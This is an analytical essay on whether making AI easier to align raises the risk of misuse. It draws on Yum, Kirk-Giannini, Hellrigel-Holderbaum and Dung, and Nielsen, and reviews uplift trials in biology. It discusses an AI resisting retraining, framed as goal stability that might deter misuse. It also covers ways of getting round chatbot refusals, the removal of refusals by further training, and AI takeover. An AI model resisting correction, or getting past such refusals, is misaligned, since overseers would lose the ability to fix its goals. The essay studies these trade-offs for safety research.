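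All this shows that restrictions are imperfect, but they can still keep out most attackers. Theft is a danger for every kind of AI, but language agents pose a special problem. A thief could redirect one by rewriting a few sentences in its files, whereas redirecting a game-trained agent might require devising a new score and retraining it.

Developers can also train models to refuse harmful requests. Yum replies that refusals were easy to bypass when he wrote, and that attackers will keep looking for ways around them, perhaps with help from language agents. He cites a reporter who in 2023 couldn't get ChatGPT to write a phishing email, but easily got it to write a convincing tech support note urging her editor to download and install a system update. He concedes that some safeguards work better, such as those that make it much harder to get inappropriate pictures from the image generator DALL-E.

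This evidence is old and concerns a very small task. A phishing email looks almost exactly like an honest email from a support desk, so a model has little basis for telling them apart. A long project to build a weapon would be harder to disguise, because it involves many requests that look suspicious together. Yum's answer is therefore convincing for brief, ordinary-looking requests but less convincing for the catastrophes that worry him most.

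A third objection is that misaligned AI is dangerous enough that AI that faithfully serves bad people adds little to the risk. Yum replies that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, citing a program that was supposed to write Christmas carols and produced nonsense, translation software that mangled a name, and a virtual assistant that gave unhelpful answers about where to find cheese. By contrast, he argues, an AI that reliably serves a destructive person would almost always be a serious danger. Kirk-Giannini disputes this comparison.

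The last objection is that malicious people are already so capable that language agents would hardly help them. Yum answers that people who cannot program have the most to gain, since they would no longer need experts to build an AI for them. But his evidence is that members of the public already spread misinformation with deepfakes, which supports the objection at least as much as his answer, because these people did harm without any further progress in alignment.

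He has a better answer for powerful organisations, and it is probably the best example in the article. Suppose such an organisation wants to use AI to build bioweapons. Its AI may be capable enough, but the organisation hesitates because the system might make an unintended error. If its leaders could read the agent's plans in plain language, they might feel safe enough to go ahead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini value readable plans because they let people catch a misbehaving agent, but here readability removes a reason for restraint. The argument holds even if the leaders are wrong to feel safe, since a botched bioweapons programme could also kill a great many people.

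### Three reasons to expect more harm than good

Yum offers three considerations to support the claim about overall harm. He describes them as speculative, more like futurology than philosophy. They refer to his table of seven possible benefits and seven possible harms of powerful, well-aligned AI. The benefits include better cancer diagnosis, wider access to education, and navigation aids for people with visual impairments. The harms include bioweapons and stock market manipulation.

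Yum's first consideration is that some of the harms would be irreversible. He writes that none of the benefits would guarantee humanity's survival, but that an advanced bioweapon could cause extinction in a single event. He connects this to Nick Bostrom's idea that humanity might one day invent something that destroys civilisation by default. Irreversibility is a good reason to give a harm extra weight, but it has no bearing on how much more likely the harm becomes. Bioweapons are also the only harm on his list that clearly fits the argument. Yum says the other six could threaten humanity's existence too if taken to the extreme, but this is hard to picture for market manipulation.

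Second, harmful uses might spread before the beneficial ones are ready. A cancer-detection system has to go through testing and approval, and the public may distrust it, whereas criminals ignore such constraints. This is plausible for medicine, but two of the benefits Yum cites, personal assistants and tools for office work, face few such hurdles and can spread very quickly. Easier alignment would also bring its main safety benefit as soon as people used the agents, without having to wait for regulatory approval.

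Yum adds in a footnote that early investment in a technology tends to favour attackers over defenders. He takes this from Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, but uses only half of their result. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

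An article in War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, explains the pattern for software. If attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws in a program, this mostly helps attackers at first, because they find flaws that defenders have missed. Eventually, defenders find every discoverable flaw, and attackers have nothing left to exploit.

Yum's early advantage for attackers may therefore be temporary. But if attackers cause a pandemic in that period, a better defence ten years later cannot undo it. The defender's later advantage matters much more for scams and cyberattacks, because society can recover from most individual losses.

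Yum's third consideration is that people can cause harm more easily than they can sustain a benefit. Once someone develops a new bioweapon, it is very hard to return to the earlier level of safety. Misinformation can quickly become hard to control, while diagnostic systems need constant work as new forms of cancer appear. He also mentions that criminals may find loopholes in predictive policing.

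But many harms need upkeep too. A scam stops working when people learn to recognise it, and a computer virus stops spreading when companies fix the flaw it uses. In the policing example, the police can also close the loopholes that criminals find. This consideration is strong for a pathogen, which spreads without further help from whoever released it, and weak for harms that an attacker has to sustain.

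All three considerations are thus most convincing for bioweapons. Even there, Yum still needs to show how much difference easier alignment would make.

### Kirk-Giannini's reply

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, a short reply in the same journal, Kirk-Giannini agrees with Yum that there may be difficult trade-offs between reducing misalignment and reducing malicious use. He disagrees about the overall balance, starting with what Yum should be comparing.

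An alignment strategy improves safety, he writes, if a safe outcome is more likely with the strategy than under some baseline. In symbols, P(safe | strategy) must be greater than P(safe | baseline). For simplicity, he takes the baseline to be a world where AI research continues at its normal rate and nobody adopts any alignment strategy. It is not enough to decide whether the harms in Yum's table outweigh the benefits. One must ask how far the strategy changes the probability and value of each outcome, and then add up the changes:

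effect of the strategy = sum over all outcomes of (p₁ × v₁ − p₀ × v₀)

Here p is an outcome's probability and v is how good or bad it is, with harms counted as negative. 1 stands for the world with the strategy and 0 for the baseline. An outcome that is equally likely and equally bad in both worlds contributes nothing.

Kirk-Giannini argues that most entries in Yum's table do not plausibly depend on alignment. Surveillance, cancer detection and educational software rely on advances in computer vision and basic language models, which he expects whether or not anyone solves the alignment problem. Checking each of the seven harms largely supports his argument.

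| Harm listed by Yum | What it mostly depends on | What easier alignment might add |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced bioweapons | Biological knowledge, laboratory skill and materials | A dependable assistant for a long project |
| Misinformation with deepfakes | Software that generates pictures, video and text | Very little |
| Attacks that make AI systems malfunction | Technical weaknesses in those systems | Very little |
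| Mass surveillance | Cameras, records and image recognition | Agents that search the records for whatever officials describe |
| Scams and cyberattacks | Persuasive writing and programming skill | Agents that carry an attack through by themselves |
| Job losses and inequality | Automation in general | More jobs that AI can do dependably |
| Market manipulation | Fast automated trading | Very little |

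Two of these are not really examples of malicious people using well-aligned AI. Automation can put people out of work without anybody wanting to hurt them. Yum cites the same economics article for this harm and for the benefits of automation. Attacks that make AI systems malfunction exploit a fault in the AI, and would work on a badly aligned system too.

Kirk-Giannini's point is hard to apply because it depends on how much alignment his baseline already includes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse seems extremely hard, and perhaps often impossible in practice, without any earlier alignment, since alignment techniques make an AI predictable and useful. A base model only continues text, so a scammer would find it much more awkward to use than a chatbot that follows instructions. If the baseline includes no alignment, several of Yum's harms are less likely than Kirk-Giannini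 suggests. If it includes the methods that companies already use, most of the harms are already present, as he suggests, but so is part of the safety that those methods provide. The second baseline is more realistic, and it means that any further improvement in alignment has a smaller effect on both the harms and safety.

Other researchers have turned the baseline requirement into a procedure for assessing misuse. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* describes the version that Kapoor and colleagues apply to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst identifies a threat, estimates the risk and the defences that would exist without these models, and looks for evidence that the models add risk. The analyst then assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk and states the remaining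 uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little risk for one kind of misuse and a considerable amount for another, a difference that a list of possible harms would not have shown. They also note that their procedure does not weigh the added risk against the added benefits, which the dispute between Yum and Kirk-Giannini requires.

That step is especially hard when one of the benefits is a lower risk of losing control of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, relying heavily on historical frequencies and past incidents, and then adds what the models contribute. It notes that this works differently for loss of control, which has no such baseline. People committed fraud long before language models existed, so past rates provide a starting point, but no AI has ever taken control from humanity. Kirk-Giannini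 asks for the right comparison, but there is far better evidence for estimating misuse risk than for estimating the risk of losing control.

### What the list of outcomes leaves out

Kirk-Giannini also objects that Yum lists bioweapons as a possible harm of advanced AI but leaves out a misalignment catastrophe. This is a serious omission, since the main argument for language agents is that they make such a catastrophe less likely. To reach his conclusion, Yum would need to show that alignment adds more expected harm from malicious use than it removes from AI that escapes control, but he does not attempt this.

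The omission also weakens Yum's point about irreversibility. He says that none of the benefits would secure humanity's survival, but a lower chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity is a benefit of that kind. Adding it to the table puts irreversible outcomes on both sides, so irreversibility alone no longer favours either side.

A complete table would also include harms that Yum missed. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments and companies already use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model gives "safe" answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the refusal prompts concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.

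Here the harm depends directly on alignment, because training a model to refuse questions about political history uses the same techniques as training it to refuse questions about bombs. But the harm has to be compared with what a government could do without these techniques. It could block chatbots altogether, and its citizens would still not get the information. Alignment makes it possible to offer a censored chatbot that people find useful enough to rely on, which may be worse than no chatbot if they don't notice what is missing. Ball and Hackemann do not conclude that researchers should stop working on alignment, which they consider necessary to prevent serious harm.

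Kirk-Giannini's last point is about harmless malfunctions such as the nonsense carols. He agrees that if misalignment were always harmless, nobody should accept more misuse to reduce it. But people who fear a misalignment catastrophe are worried about advanced agents that competently pursue ends nobody intended, and failures of simple systems are poor evidence about those agents. Events since 2024 support him. The agents that attacked Hugging Face competently did something unintended. The attack was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it resembled the feared kind of failure much more than a mangled translation does.

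### Working out the difference for surveillance

Surveillance appears in Yum's table and is also one of Kirk-Giannini's examples of something that would happen anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 governments would use AI to watch their citizens closely within ten years even if alignment got no easier. They need cameras, phone records and facial recognition software, none of which has goals to align. If alignment does get easier, an official can tell an agent in one sentence to find the people who organise protests and keep files on them, and the agent will do so without straying from the task. Suppose this leads two more governments to start surveillance programmes, bringing the total to 42. Simply listing surveillance as a harm of language agents risks blaming them for all 42 programmes, although only two depend on easier alignment.

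The severity of the harm can change as well, because the other 40 governments also get better tools. Suppose surveillance does 10 units of harm in each country at the baseline and 12 with the more obedient agents. The total rises from 400 units across 40 countries to 504 across 42. Easier alignment is responsible for 104 of the 504 units, or about a fifth, and 80 of those 104 come from countries that would have watched their citizens anyway. Kirk-Giannini is right that most of the harm would exist without easier alignment, but easier alignment still adds to the harm in countries where surveillance was already coming.

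For bioweapons, suppose, again with invented numbers, that easier alignment raises the chance of a catastrophic attack over the same ten years from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. This increase is much smaller than the one in the surveillance example, but easier alignment would account for half of the total risk. The risk would double only if attackers were held back by the lack of a dependable assistant. If they mostly lack laboratory skill or materials, a more obedient AI might hardly change it. Kirk-Giannini himself accepts that this is a serious concern for alignment research. Whether the extra 1 in 1,000 is worth accepting depends on how much the chance of an equally bad misalignment catastrophe falls when alignment is easier.

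### What survives on each side

Yum's claim that easier alignment makes harmful AI more likely holds up, although the size of the effect varies widely. It should be largest for long projects that need a dependable agent and for organisations that hold back because they do not trust their AI. It is probably close to zero for deepfakes. The claim that language agents do more harm than good could still be true, but Yum has not given enough support for it. He is more cautious in his closing pages, where he says it would be rash to conclude that people should avoid language agents entirely. He asks for separate defences against malicious people and misbehaving AI, and for researchers to study the two risks together.

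Kirk-Giannini's method is more convincing than any conclusion about which risk is larger. He gives no probabilities, so he has not shown that language agents make the world safer overall, only that Yum has not shown they make it less safe. His baseline also needs to change before anyone can use it to choose between paradigms, because if companies did not build language agents, they would probably build another kind of AI and align it as well as they could, and criminals would try to use that too.

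## Whether reducing misalignment must increase misuse

Yum and Kirk-Giannini disagreed about how much easier alignment would increase misuse, but it may not have to increase misuse at all. If the meaning of alignment linked misalignment risk to misuse risk, no method could reduce one without raising the other. If the link comes from current methods, better ones might avoid it.

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that the link between alignment and misuse follows from the definition of alignment. A completely aligned AI tries to do what its operators want, "whatever that is", so if they want to dominate other people, it will try to help them. He was writing about AGI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who examine his argument, define AGI as AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people, a more demanding definition than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's. Friederich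 thought that a group with a near-monopoly on such systems might have far more power than any present technology provides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that anyone who thinks such an AI could overpower humanity on its own account should also think it could do so on behalf of the people who control it.

### Whose wishes the AI serves

One reply to Friederich is that the conclusion depends on the alignment target. If an AI serves the members of some group and gives no weight to anyone else, the members can use it against outsiders, and nothing in the AI's goals limits the harm to them. But if the group includes every being whose interests matter morally, there are no outsiders. Misuse therefore doesn't follow from the concept of alignment alone.

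This reply partly changes the meaning of "aligned". Friederich meant an AI that serves its operators. An AI that serves everybody will sometimes have to refuse its operators, so he could say that it isn't aligned in his sense. Both sides can be right, because an AI that always obeys its operators is open to misuse by definition, but nobody has to build one. Companies do have a reason to build something close to it, though. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that customers will pay more for an AI that serves them, even if this weakens its protections against misuse.

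Serving everybody is also much harder to define. If two countries claim the same island, an AI that serves both countries needs a rule for settling the dispute, and whoever writes the rule gains a good deal of influence. The reply to Friederich shows that a safe target is conceivable, but it doesn't show that anybody knows how to specify one.

In practice, the target can also change after the developers have finished. People who get hold of a model, including one built to serve all of humanity, can use alignment techniques to make it serve them instead. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that even the people the model was originally meant to serve may face misuse.

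### Partial and temporary alignment

Alignment also comes in degrees. A fully aligned AI that runs a city's water supply for a board of directors would want everything the directors want, including, if they are vindictive, cutting off a district that voted against them. A partially aligned one might share their wish for clean water and their view that it should never take over other systems, but not their wish to punish the district. It would be less likely to escape control than a misaligned AI, and it would also be of little help to directors who wanted to misuse it.

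Partial alignment can also leave both risks in place. The water system might follow short-term orders faithfully while pursuing a long-term aim of its own, so it could cut off the district when a director told it to and still try to seize power later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn about this combination because a single act of misuse might be catastrophic if the AI is powerful enough, so a malicious person may not need an AI that stays loyal for long.

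They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. An AI is statically aligned if its goals match its target's goals now, whether or not they still match later. It is dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching as the target's goals change, perhaps because its ultimate goal is to do whatever the target wants at the time. Suppose a vindictive water board replaces today's decent one in five years. A statically aligned AI keeps the decent board's goals and won't help with the punishment, but a dynamically aligned AI adopts the new board's goals and shuts the valves.

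The static system is less safe than it sounds because it can become misaligned when the decent board changes its mind for a good reason. If the directors drop a plan for a new reservoir after learning that it would flood a village, the system may keep trying to build it. Dynamic alignment avoids this problem, but it lets people carry out long plans, including malicious ones, whose goals shift along the way.

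These distinctions give several combinations, which the table rates roughly for an AI of fixed ability.

| What the AI is like | Misalignment risk | Misuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues goals that nobody gave it and nobody can steer it | High | Low |
| It fully serves a small group, even as the group's goals change | Low | High |
| It keeps a small group's original goals after the group has changed its own | Rises over time | Lower, especially for long plans |
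| It follows short orders but has long-term aims of its own | High | High |
| It rules out seizing power and mass harm, and is unreliable in smaller matters | Low | Low |
| It serves everyone, even as their goals change, and nobody can retrain it | Low | Low |

The concept of alignment does not rule out the last two rows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest other ways to achieve low risk of both misuse and misalignment. One is to give an AI closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, instead of open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure, because extreme power helps much less with a goal that ends tonight. Another is to build AI that follows rules of thumb suited to particular situations and does not plan ahead.

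The second idea is hard to rely on, partly for reasons its proponents give. Planning is so useful that a very capable AI would probably learn to do it. Training could also produce rules of thumb that favour gaining power, if it kept rewarding them. Closed-ended goals look more promising, but they do less against misuse than against misalignment, because an attacker may also want something that can be finished quickly.

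### Techniques that work in both directions

How likely developers are to reach the safe combinations depends on the tools they have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine several and tentatively conclude that some influential alignment techniques, to the extent that they work, raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

The most widely used group of methods is learning from feedback. In its standard form, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the first. One variant drops the second model and trains directly on the comparisons. In another, constitutional AI, the feedback comes from a language model instead of people. Developers usually want the trained model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

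Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to everyone, including people who want dangerous information. Training it to be harmless counteracts this by teaching it to refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment training still increases misuse risk overall, because they expect a model without it to be of little use for causing a catastrophe. Attackers also exploit conflicts between these aims, for example by wording a request so that refusing looks unhelpful. And a small amount of further training can undo the refusals.

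Evidence that refusals are weak mostly shows that they fail to prevent misuse, not that alignment training increases it. To argue that it does increase misuse, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung rely on the comparison with a model that had no alignment training, and on the fact that other people can reuse the technique. They cite "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022), which acknowledges that constitutional AI lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend, and so makes it easier to "train pernicious systems".

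A company that uses feedback training only to improve the refusals of an already helpful chatbot probably lowers the risk of misuse by ordinary users. But other people can still use the same method for their own ends, as in Ball and Hackemann's example of censorship. The effect of feedback training on misuse therefore depends on which behaviour the developer is adding and who else can use the method.

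It is also unclear whether feedback training produces static or dynamic alignment. Training a model to follow instructions looks dynamic, because its behaviour changes whenever the instructions do, while training it on a fixed set of human preferences looks static. Most chatbots are trained in both ways, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave the question of which matters more to experiments.

Editing a model's internal representations gives more direct control. Researchers train a separate program to recognise what a network is representing from its internal activity. They then insert a chosen pattern of activity, such as one associated with honesty, to change how the model behaves. They can make a model more honest or less prone to seek power, but they can just as easily do the opposite. The technique therefore lowers misalignment risk when people use it carefully, but raises misuse risk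 when malicious people use it.

Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to trick it with a prompt, but fewer people can retrain it or edit its representations. Retraining it on feedback requires at least a service that lets customers adjust the model. Editing representations requires access to the network's internal activity, which only the developer and people with the weights have.

Developers could also misuse AI themselves, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the most straightforward scenario. Developers are the most skilled at changing an AI's goals, and a government or dictator could force them to do it. Refusals offer little protection because developers can train them away. Developers could even leave a well-behaved AI unchanged and use what they learned from it to align a second AI with malicious goals.

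Robustness rates best in their assessment. A robust AI behaves reliably even in unfamiliar situations or when given inputs designed to trick it. A robust chatbot, for example, would keep refusing to help an attacker however he worded his request. There may be no direct route from robustness work to a misuse catastrophe, because it makes an AI's existing behaviour more stable without giving anyone a new way to change it.

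The advantage of robustness depends on the AI's original goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system, so mistakes in those goals would be very hard to correct. Robustness could also help a malicious developer, such as a censor who wants a chatbot that no citizen can persuade to discuss a banned subject. It therefore reduces misuse by outsiders much more clearly than misuse by whoever sets the goals.

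They propose a research programme, which they call worst-case AI safety, to look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving people fine control over what an AI does. They also want papers on alignment techniques to include a short assessment of how malicious people might use those techniques. Most of the techniques they examine give people that fine control, so the tradeoff seems more likely in practice than the definitions alone would suggest. However, they examine only a few techniques, in a field that was changing quickly.

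### Accepting correction and refusing orders

Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. This is valuable because training may give an AI the wrong goals, which people would then need to fix. But if an AI accepts whatever new goals its controllers choose, they can also repurpose it to do harm.

Suppose a drug company's AI refuses to design a compound because it believes the compound is a poison. The company explains that it is a cancer drug, as many toxic compounds are, and prepares to retrain the AI to cooperate. If the AI allows this, a director who wants a poison can get one by telling the same story, but if it resists, an honest company can't correct a mistaken refusal. An AI that could always tell an honest company from a malicious director would avoid this problem, but it would need excellent judgment, and people would need good reason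 to trust that judgment over their own.

The conflict is limited because an AI can refuse an order without resisting changes to itself. It could decline to design the compound and still let the company retrain it. This would protect against misuse by customers who can only type requests, while still letting developers fix mistakes. It would not protect against the developers themselves or against thieves who had stolen the weights. The company could require several people to approve any retraining, but that safeguard would depend on the company's procedures rather than on the AI.

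Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a superhuman AI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed. For the same reason, they suggest reconsidering goal stability, an AI's tendency to preserve its own goals. Researchers usually treat goal stability as a warning sign because an AI with bad goals would defend those too, but it might also make an AI harder to misuse. They ask whether developers could get this benefit without adding much risk of an AI takeover.

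Building an AI that nobody can retrain would be dangerous at present. Stable goals help only if the original goals are right, and the attack on Hugging Face by agents in July 2026 suggests that developers cannot yet count on getting them right. It is easier to recover from an AI that malicious people can retrain than from one that nobody can, unless they do something irreversible first.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about an AI that people can control well enough to carry out complicated plans but that doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers could build such an AI without making any single bad decision, because they have strong commercial reasons to make an AI follow instructions, and few customers want an assistant that resists them.

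### Whether less agency helps

A second tradeoff may come from an AI's degree of agency, meaning how coherently and independently it pursues goals over long periods. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that less agency lowers misalignment risk but raises misuse risk. An AI that pursues few goals of its own is less likely to pursue one that nobody intended. But it also can't decide to resist misuse, so an attacker who gets past its training meets no further resistance. Predictors that do not act would be an extreme case of low agency.

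This applies to AI with superhuman abilities. For weaker systems, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say nearly the opposite. They say present agents are especially vulnerable to misuse because they give an attacker more places to interfere. The damage can also be worse, because an agent can carry out a dangerous order without further help. At this level, adding agency probably raises both misuse and misalignment risk. It would lower misuse risk only once agents could recognise and resist attackers, and only if their developers had given them a reason to.

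A person who misuses a passive system, even a superhuman one, still has to act on its output himself. If it gives him a plan for a cyberattack, he needs the time and skill to carry it out, or accomplices who might report him. An obedient agent would remove those obstacles. Less agency therefore raises misuse risk only if an AI's willingness to refuse protects people better than the work left for the attacker. Until AI refuses very reliably, that work may well be the better protection.

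### Nielsen's argument about speed

The arguments so far concern people who misuse an alignment technique or an aligned AI. Michael Nielsen, a former quantum computing researcher and the author of a book on neural networks, raises a different objection in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that alignment work makes powerful AI commercially usable, and so helps people discover cheap ways to cause enormous destruction sooner.

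Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use and could end humanity, or perhaps kill more than 90% of people. This is a more extreme version of Bostrom's idea, which also covers expensive technologies. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which immune defences might fail to recognise. Nielsen argues that immense destruction can be cheap, contrary to many people's intuition. His example is that one person can start a fire for nothing and cause billions of dollars of damage.

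If such recipes exist, superhuman AI would probably find them sooner than people, and would help people without expertise use them. Alignment matters here because it affects how soon that AI arrives. Early chatbots were often offensive. Training on human feedback, which researchers had developed partly for safety, made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, governments and the press. Its success drew huge sums into a race to build the more powerful systems those researchers feared.

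Nielsen describes most alignment work as market-supplied safety, which companies pay for because it makes their products easier to sell. There is no similar market reward for protecting the world from recipes for ruin. He also thinks refusals are inherently unstable because they lack a goal as clear as "understand reality as deeply as possible." People will always argue about what an AI should refuse to reveal, and some armies and open-source groups will want no limits at all.

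He wants developers to align powerful AI, but he thinks people have mistaken one part of safety for the whole. He compares them to a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms would help, but a swimmer who trained nothing else would get worse overall.

Nielsen restated the argument in sharper terms in February 2026, and now calls the idea of a powerful and stably aligned AI an oxymoron. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) separates technical alignment, which makes AI systems controllable, from external alignment, which makes the world outside them safe. He compares building a powerful aligned AI to making matches "safe" for fire. Societies mostly leave matches alone and rely on building materials, fire codes and alarms. One estimate he cites puts American spending on fire protection at $273 billion in 2014, when fires still caused $55 billion in losses.

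His best new example is Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of many organisms. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life, and the model is very poor at generating viruses that infect humans. But the developers warned that further training might circumvent this safeguard. Honest companies have a reason to do that training, because gene therapies use modified viruses to deliver genes into human cells. They may therefore remove the safeguard before anyone malicious uses the model.

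Nielsen redefines the alignment problem as the question of how a civilisation can keep supplying enough safety to survive and flourish while preserving humane values. The civilisation would have to solve this problem repeatedly as new technologies appeared. Keeping AI under control is one part of the problem.

If he is right, even techniques that seem to avoid the tradeoff may still be subject to it. Making an AI more robust gives attackers no new way to control it, but businesses would be more willing to buy it, and their money would pay for the next model. His argument would clearly not cover alignment work only if that work made AI safer without making it more attractive to customers.

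### Objections to Nielsen

An aligned AI could decline to do dangerous research. Its developers might train it not to create technologies that human institutions can't handle, and a superhuman AI should be better than people at foreseeing such dangers. People sometimes decline such research too. Many of the scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria publicly gave up that work after considering the danger.

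A story that Nielsen tells for a slightly different purpose gives good reason to doubt such foresight. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had expected to play no part in the explosion contributed a great deal. An AI would know more than they did, but it would also be working closer to the edge of its own knowledge. An AI that declines is also no help if a rival builds one that doesn't, but if it were well ahead of its rivals, it could still help people prepare defences before the others caught up.

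The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that if one superhuman AI is going to dominate all the others, then aligning it is the goal. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only part of the goal, and that companies will spend plenty of money on it anyway. He thinks alignment work has probably made such an AI less likely ever to appear but brought its possible arrival closer, though he admits that the issue is very complicated.

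Another objection is that a rogue AI wouldn't need a new weapon. Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case of the danger from concentrated destructive power. But an AI that ran ordinary robots, power stations and food deliveries could kill people by withholding what they need to live, using only existing technology. Defences against every possible engineered virus would not stop it. Nielsen could answer that the AI is itself the recipe for ruin, but in a postscript to the 2025 essay he concedes that the first superhuman AI would probably be extremely expensive, which would put it outside his definition, though he expects cheap ones to follow. External alignment is therefore not a substitute for keeping AI under control.

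Two of Nielsen's claims are also in tension. He says that companies will always pay for plenty of alignment work because it sells, and that the people who do this work have made disaster more likely by speeding up AI. But if companies would have found somebody else to do the work anyway, each of those people sped up AI only a little. Kirk-Giannini's question about the baseline applies here too, and Nielsen doesn't estimate how much later powerful AI would have arrived without these people. His argument is more convincing as advice about where one more safety researcher could do the most good than as evidence that less alignment research would make the world safer.

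## How much language models have helped people do harm

The disputes so far have mostly been about how much AI might help malicious people. Since 2025, researchers have also tried to measure its actual effect. They have given volunteers tasks in a biology laboratory and on practice computer networks, and they have tested models working alone. One company has also described a real espionage campaign. These pieces of evidence measure different things, which explains much of the apparent contradiction between them. One careful trial found almost no effect, while OpenAI now gives one of its models the company's highest rating for hacking ability.

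### How researchers measure uplift

Most studies of uplift are randomised controlled trials, the method doctors use to test drugs. Researchers assign people at random to two groups, give one group an AI system, set both groups the same task and compare the results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run such trials with language models and who described several ways a trial can mislead.

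Researchers can't recruit terrorists for a trial, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. Skill with AI also matters. One expert expected a complete beginner to gain little from a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Researchers also have to pick one route to harm to keep the study manageable, and if AI doesn't help on that route, it may still help on others.

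The result can also depend on what the control group uses. Some control groups have only a search engine, while others have expert advice or other software, and the same AI will look more useful when compared with a search engine alone. People in the control group can also cheat by opening a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get hold of the drug. The AI may also change during the study. One expert found that a model had begun refusing many more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

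Even a perfect trial would measure only part of what matters. The number of extra successful attacks that AI causes is

extra successes = n₁ × p₁ − n₀ × p₀

where n is the number of people who try, p is the share who succeed, and 1 and 0 stand for the world with the AI and the world without it. A trial estimates the two values of p. It can't estimate n, because the researchers recruit people to make the attempt. If AI leaves the success rate at 1% but makes ten times as many people think an attack is worth trying, there will be ten times as many successful attacks, and a trial would report no uplift.

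A model's capability, a person's success in using it and actual harm are also different things. A model may answer virology questions better than most virologists, yet few people may be able to put the answers to use. A volunteer may get further in a laboratory with a model's help and never hurt anyone. And a criminal who uses a chatbot to rob a company might have robbed it anyway. Testing a model alone shows only what the model can do. Researchers need a trial to find out whether people benefit. To find out whether AI has added to the harm in the world, they need real cases and a good estimate of what the attackers would have managed without it.

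### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best trial in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked in a laboratory without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each result came from.

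Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without them (6.6%).

This is only weak evidence that the models didn't help, since the two groups differed by a single success. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The work turned out to be much harder than expected, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

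Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the range extends from a small handicap to a more than twofold improvement. For the core sequence as a whole, the same model gives a factor of 1.32, which would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 8.7%, or about two more successes per hundred attempts.

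The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. However, it agrees with how far people got in the tasks, since a larger share of the AI group had succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. AI seems to have helped people start more than finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy what someone does on video than to follow a written description. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that they were missing out.

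*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect for work done entirely on computers. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult questions and design problems relevant to biological security. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had answered four of the question sets without language models, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

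Both studies used models from roughly the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference between 4.16 and 1.4 probably comes largely from the tasks. Answering a question about a procedure requires knowledge, which a language model can supply, but carrying out the procedure also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study too small to give statistically significant results, likewise separates "real uplift" from uplift in knowledge. Answering exam questions isn't the main obstacle to building a weapon, and the 4.16 figure leaves out the laboratory work an attacker would have to do.

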